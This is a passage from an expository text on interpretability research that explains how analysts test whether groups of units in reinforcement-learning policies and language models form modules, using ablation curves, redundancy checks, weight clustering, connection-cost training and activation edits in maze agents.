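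Averaging over situations can hide concentration too. If half the frames contain only a saw and half only an enemy, and the agent uses a different factor for each, the ratio is 1 in every frame but 2 for the averaged effects. Both numbers are correct, since the agent relies on one factor at a time and on two over a whole game.

### Removing and restoring parts in order

A removal curve shows how performance falls as the analyst removes more and more parts, starting with the one that has the largest effect. If the work is concentrated, the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens. The analyst should compare it with curves for random removal orders, because removing half of a layer usually does damage in any order. The analyst should also rank the parts on one set of levels and draw the curve on another, so that parts ranked highly by luck do not make the first drop look too steep.

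*How Do You Act?* (2020) reports something close to a removal curve for trained policies. It describes 29 ablations that set varying proportions of the units in a single layer to zero, and compares the activity in each case with a recording of the intact network. It also correlates each unit's activations with the policy's outputs over an episode. Correlation takes less computation than removal, but it is a poor basis for ranking the parts because a unit can correlate strongly with the output without influencing it.

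Redundancy distorts both the ratio and the curve. Suppose an intact agent scores 10 points. Factors A and B both detect saws, and either is enough to earn 8 of the points. Factors C and D earn 1 point each. Removing A or B alone costs nothing, so the single effects are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The participation ratio is 2, which wrongly suggests that C and D carry the work. Restoring the factors one at a time, after removing all of them, gives a different impression:

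| Number of factors removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score when removing C, D, A, B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Score when restoring A, C, D, B | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The removal curve stays nearly flat until the end and then drops sharply, as it would if the work were spread across the whole layer. But the restoration curve shows that a single factor is enough to recover most of the score. Comparing the two curves can therefore reveal redundancy.

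A quicker check compares the sum of the effects of removing each factor alone with the effect of removing them all at once. Here the sum is 2 and the joint effect is 10, so some factors must be able to replace others. The sum can also exceed the joint effect. If two factors are both necessary for a jump, removing either one loses the jump's full value, so the sum counts that value twice.

Redundancy is common enough to matter. The CoinRun agent still avoided many saws after losing its saw factor. Filan (2024) points out in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that some training methods also encourage redundancy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, favours networks that store the same information in several places. A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect, because it encourages each unit to draw on many units in the previous layer.

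### Why a factor is not yet a module

A factor with a large effect may still not be a module, since units can be active together just because the things they respond to occur together. In the video game Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so units that track that paddle and units that track the ball will be active together. A factorisation may well put them into one factor, which an analyst would probably call "ball".

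Soligo and colleagues found that this difference matters to the policy. They trained a Pong agent under a penalty that removed most of its connections, and the remaining weights linked the actions strongly to the opponent's position. Such a policy could fail against an opponent that moved differently, a flaw another group had already found by a different method. When Soligo and colleagues retrained the agent without the opponent's position, its performance fell only slightly.

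Conversely, one module can produce several patterns. In a module that steers an agent horizontally, some units might respond to a target on the left and others to a target on the right. The two sets would never be active together, so NMF would put them into separate factors, even if they receive the same inputs and feed the same two actions. Filan sometimes groups units by the square of their rank correlation, which is also high when one unit's activation rises as the other's falls. That measure would group the left and right units together, but it could also group two unrelated units that happen to respond to opposite circumstances.

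A module can span several layers, in which case NMF on one layer finds at most part of it. The task decomposition that recovered three independent networks instead grouped units across layers.

To show that a group is a module, the analyst needs to establish that it has sparse connections to other groups. Soligo and colleagues measure this with the isolation of a group $C$:

$$I(C)=\frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}}+W_{\text{ext}}},$$

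where $W_{\text{int}}$ is the sum of the absolute weights between members of the group, and $W_{\text{ext}}$ is the sum of those between members and non-members. A group with no outside connections scores 1. If every weight in a network were the same size, dividing each layer in half would give two groups with an isolation of only 1/3, because twice as much weight would cross the boundary as would lie within either group.

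Absolute weights can mislead, however. In the earlier example with output weights of 1, −2, 0 and 0.1, they make the first two units look like the output's main source, although the units' effects cancel. Filan also notes that in networks with rectifiers, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change what the network computes, so the apparent strength of a connection is partly arbitrary.

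The analyst therefore also needs evidence that removing the group damages some abilities much more than others. In Filan's idealised modular network, each group carries out one sub-task that no other group does, and every sub-task is necessary for good performance. A table showing how much removing each group (rows) damages each ability (columns) would then have one large entry in every row and every column.

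*Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) describes a practical way to compare such rows. It divides the second-to-last layer of a wire-following robot's policy into ten groups of neurons, removes each group in turn, and records how the outputs change on eight test images from each of three categories. This gives each group a profile of 48 numbers. If a group helps the robot turn left, removing it should change the outputs for wires that turn left. Researchers can then match groups from different training runs by their profiles, even though the individual neurons have nothing in common. A module that reappears in several runs is less likely to be an accident of one network, but a similar profile doesn't show that the group has few connections to the rest of the network.

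### Clusters in the weights of ordinary networks

Filan tested whether ordinary training produces groups with sparse outside connections. The networks were mostly image classifiers, and none was a policy. Each neuron or channel became a point in a graph, with links as strong as the absolute weights between them. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divided the points into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$, usually 12, while trying to keep this quantity low:

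$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The numerator is the weight of the links that leave group $i$, and the denominator is the total weight of the links attached to its members. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives the average share of a group's link weight that leaves the group.

Any uneven set of weights can form clusters by chance, so Filan also clustered copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Six large networks trained on ImageNet photographs were each more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. Small fully connected classifiers trained without a penalty on the weights usually passed a similar test. Medium-sized convolutional networks were typically no more clustered than their shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning, which removes the smallest weights.

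A network can pass this test even when its groups are strongly connected to each other. Filan also trained networks to compute many polynomials from two numbers, a task with obvious shared sub-steps. All five networks trained without pruning or a weight penalty were more clustered than every shuffled version. Their n-cut averaged 9.8, so about 82 per cent of the weight attached to a group led outside it, compared with 85 per cent after shuffling. Pruning lowered these figures to 67 and 78 per cent. An analyst could therefore hardly study one of these groups while ignoring the rest of the network.

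Filan next removed the groups, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from removing random groups of the same size in the same layer, using 19 random groups for each comparison. In all four kinds of network tested, unusually many groups were highly important for accuracy, but the typical group was not always important. Groups based on weights across a whole network averaged 1.21 in a large ImageNet classifier but 0.68 in a medium-sized one, where 1 means the same damage as a random group.

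The damage was also rarely selective. Removing a group that served particular classes of image should have hurt those classes much more than others, but there was almost no sign of this. Classes may be the wrong thing to test, because a group that detects edges would be useful for all of them. In support of this explanation, Filan found that a single artificial image could often excite a whole group more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the group's members respond to related features.

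Groups based on activity did about as well in these tests as groups based on weights, but the two methods may not have found the same groups. In the digit classifiers that Lange, Rolnick and Kording studied, groups based on activity had few members in common with groups based on downstream effect.

### Policies trained to be modular

Soligo and colleagues did not wait for modules to appear. They gave each neuron a position on a plane and added a cost for long connections to the training objective:

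$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum_{i,j}\log\big((d_{ij}-d_s)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big).$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons in adjacent layers, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, $d_s$ adjusts how much distance matters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm penalises one large weight less than several small ones, so training tends to remove connections altogether. The program also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens important connections. After 4 million frames, it deletes the weakest weights and trains for another 2 million without the penalty.

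The three tasks come from Minigrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In the first, the agent walks to the correct key out of two on a 4-by-4 grid. In the second, it walks to a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is the same as the second but in three dimensions, on a 3-by-3-by-2 grid. The agent receives the coordinates of each object relative to itself, so horizontal and vertical information is already separate in the input. The policy has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

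The groups for movement along each axis became more distinct as the penalty increased. In the obstacle tasks, the groups eventually became fully independent, but the networks also made less and less use of information about obstacles. This makes sense, because the agent needs both coordinates of an obstacle to know whether a step to the right is safe, and independent groups cannot combine them. It may also explain part of the drop in performance. When modules emerged, average returns had fallen by 11.4 per cent in the flat obstacle task and 12.5 per cent in the three-dimensional one, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer, though the final networks had at least about 90 per cent fewer parameters.

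To find the groups automatically, the team extended the Louvain algorithm, which moves points between groups as long as this increases the weight within groups relative to a random network. In layered networks, the standard version tends to cut a module into pieces, because inputs fan out to many neurons and neurons connect only to adjacent layers. The extended version groups the neurons without the inputs, then assigns each input to the group it connects to most strongly. Finally, it merges neighbouring groups whenever this raises the sum of their isolation and agreement scores. Agreement measures how well the groups found from weights match a second set found from correlated activity, and it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

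| Penalty $\lambda$ | Isolation after merging | Agreement before merging | Agreement after merging |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

The last column overstates how well activity reveals structure, because the program chose the merges partly to raise that score. Before merging, agreement was 0.14 under the weakest penalty shown and 0.48 under the strongest. Co-activity is therefore a poor guide to the wiring of these networks unless training has made them very sparse, and even then it is only a moderate guide.

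Nobody knows the true modules of a trained policy, so neither column measures agreement with a correct answer. The closest substitute is the geometry of the task, which the groups matched well. Horizontal coordinates fell in the same group as the actions for moving left and right, and this pattern recurred when the team repeated the training from different random starts.

The team then changed the weights of one group at a time and ran 10,000 episodes. Setting every weight in a group to −50 was meant to disable it. In one strongly penalised network for the key task, disabling a group this way cut vertical moves from 51 to 2 per cent of all actions. The groups were less cleanly separated under a weaker penalty, where disabling one cut vertical moves from 50 to 5 per cent, but disabling the other cut horizontal moves only from 50 to 28 per cent.

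The test itself partly causes these drops. Each group includes the outputs for its own actions, and large negative weights into an output usually suppress that action whatever the hidden neurons compute. A better test is whether the rest of the policy still works. Soligo and colleagues argue that it does, because a smaller share of actions in the obstacle tasks ended in failure after the change. But in their three-dimensional example, disabling the group for forward and backward movement lowered the success rate from 77 to 40 per cent. The figures imply that an average episode grew from about 3 actions to about 25, so failures per action would fall even if the agent had become no safer.

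Reversing the signs of the weights gives stronger evidence of function. In the key task, before the change, vertical moves that ended an episode reached the right key 37 times for every failure. After the team reversed the signs in the vertical group, such moves failed 103 times for every success. The group therefore determined the direction of vertical moves as well as making them available. Altering random groups of the same number of weights would have been a useful control. Soligo and colleagues describe the tests as preliminary and suggest that changing activations instead of weights may be more informative.

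The results are discouraging for ordinary training. Networks trained without the penalty had groups that were significantly less isolated than those in any penalised version, even though these tasks divide neatly into axes and the inputs are already separate. NMF on an ordinary policy for the same task might still return one factor for horizontal position and another for vertical, because the two vary independently in the recordings. Those factors would describe the task correctly even though the weights behind them mixed both axes.

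No published study appears to have applied NMF to an ordinarily trained policy and found groups that pass both tests. The CoinRun study comes closest, because removing its factors caused fairly selective damage. But the study did not test whether each factor's units had few connections to the rest of the network, and the factors were already nearly single channels.

### Two agents in mazes

Ordinary policies can represent a goal in very different ways, as two maze agents show. Mini and colleagues could often redirect one of them, a cheese-seeking agent, by raising a single activation in one of its 11 cheese-tracking channels. They report that this edit works reliably for targets in the upper right, where the cheese was during training, and less reliably elsewhere.

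They also measured how much the other ten channels add. For each square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves that lead directly to it. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 after editing one channel and 0.695 after editing all 11. One channel therefore achieves most of what the 11 achieve together, much like the first step of a restoration curve, although the 11 are only part of the mechanism. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team used hand-tuned values of 5.5 for the single channel and 1.0 for each of the 11.

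Researchers later found a different arrangement in an agent for Heist, a maze game where the player must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese agent. When the researchers placed each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all four, but at different levels. As the agent walked towards them, the activity for different targets rose and fell almost in parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in two of the layers.

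The researchers could change the agent's target by shifting every activation in a layer by the same amount. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials when no shift was applied. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The target that a given shift will produce is hard to predict, and such large shifts create activations that may never occur in play.

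The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the targets. Setting the activations in chosen regions to zero made the agent avoid those regions, even though nothing blocked its way, regardless of which target was there. Zeroing activations in 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

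NMF on rectified recordings would miss this signal, because −12.6 and −0.8 both become zero, so a region still to visit looks the same as a finished one. Semi-NMF would preserve the difference, as would splitting positive and negative values into separate columns. The loss matters less if the network applies a rectifier next, because some other activity must then carry the information. An analyst could test this by setting only the negative activations to zero and checking whether the agent's route changes.

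Even with the signs intact, shared channels make factors hard to name correctly. If one pattern appears with a coefficient of 1 for the blue key, 2 for the green and 3 for the red, NMF correctly returns a single factor. Its strongest examples all show the red key, so the analyst may call it a red-key detector, but removing it would affect how the agent pursues every key. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many features as the layers had channels. These features again responded to several targets at different strengths, so the sharing does not seem to be caused by having too few channels.

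The comparison shows that a method suited to the first agent can fail on the second. It does not establish that agents with one goal develop dedicated channels and agents with several goals share them, because the two agents also differ in depth, number of channels and training levels, and most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of one network.

### A search for modules in language models

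*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* (2022) describes a search for modules in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. The ideal result would have been a part responsible for writing code, so that a model reduced to that part would continue even a passage of Shakespeare with code. The search covered the models with 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters and found no strong evidence for or against modules.

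The first idea was to look for bottlenecks. If modules do their own work and pass on only short summaries, the output of a stage should depend on its input through relatively few directions. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and its number of non-zero singular values counts these directions:

$$J_{ij}=\frac{\partial\,\text{output}_i}{\partial\,\text{input}_j}.$$

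This doesn't work for the whole model, because each layer adds its result to a running sum. The output therefore contains a copy of the input, which can pass through every direction even if the computation alongside it has a bottleneck.

Examining single blocks without the running sum was also inconclusive. Attention blocks, which move information between words, showed no clear bottleneck. The fully connected blocks did, with about 1,240 non-zero singular values for an input of two tokens (words or pieces of words) and about 9,200 for 34 tokens. But these blocks process each token separately, so the count grows with the length of the text. They also contain rectifiers, and a hidden unit that outputs zero doesn't pass on small changes in its input. A low count may therefore reflect many inactive units rather than modules.

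Longer texts might have revealed a limit, but the calculation for 34 tokens already took about 20 minutes, and the matrix for a text long enough to show whether there was one would have needed about 1.4 terabytes. Even a clear bottleneck would not have answered the main question, because a bottleneck limits how much information passes through a stage but doesn't show which units belong together.

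The second approach was to compare the models' internal states for ten texts: four news articles, three machine-learning papers and three pieces of code. In both models, the states for different texts were similar in the first layers and then became less similar. Near the final layers, the states for texts of the same kind became more alike, especially for the research papers and some of the code, but those for the news articles did not resemble one another much. This is weak evidence for separate parts, because similar states could reflect shared vocabulary or subject matter, and one set of units can produce different states for different texts.

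A more direct test would record which attention heads and fully connected blocks are active for each kind of text, and then remove them. A first look at individual heads in the smaller model showed no clearer separation between the kinds of text. The more recent weekday experiment in GPT-2 Large intervened on groups of neurons, but for much narrower concepts. Its shared core of neurons resembles the Heist agent's shared channels more than it resembles a separate module for each concept.
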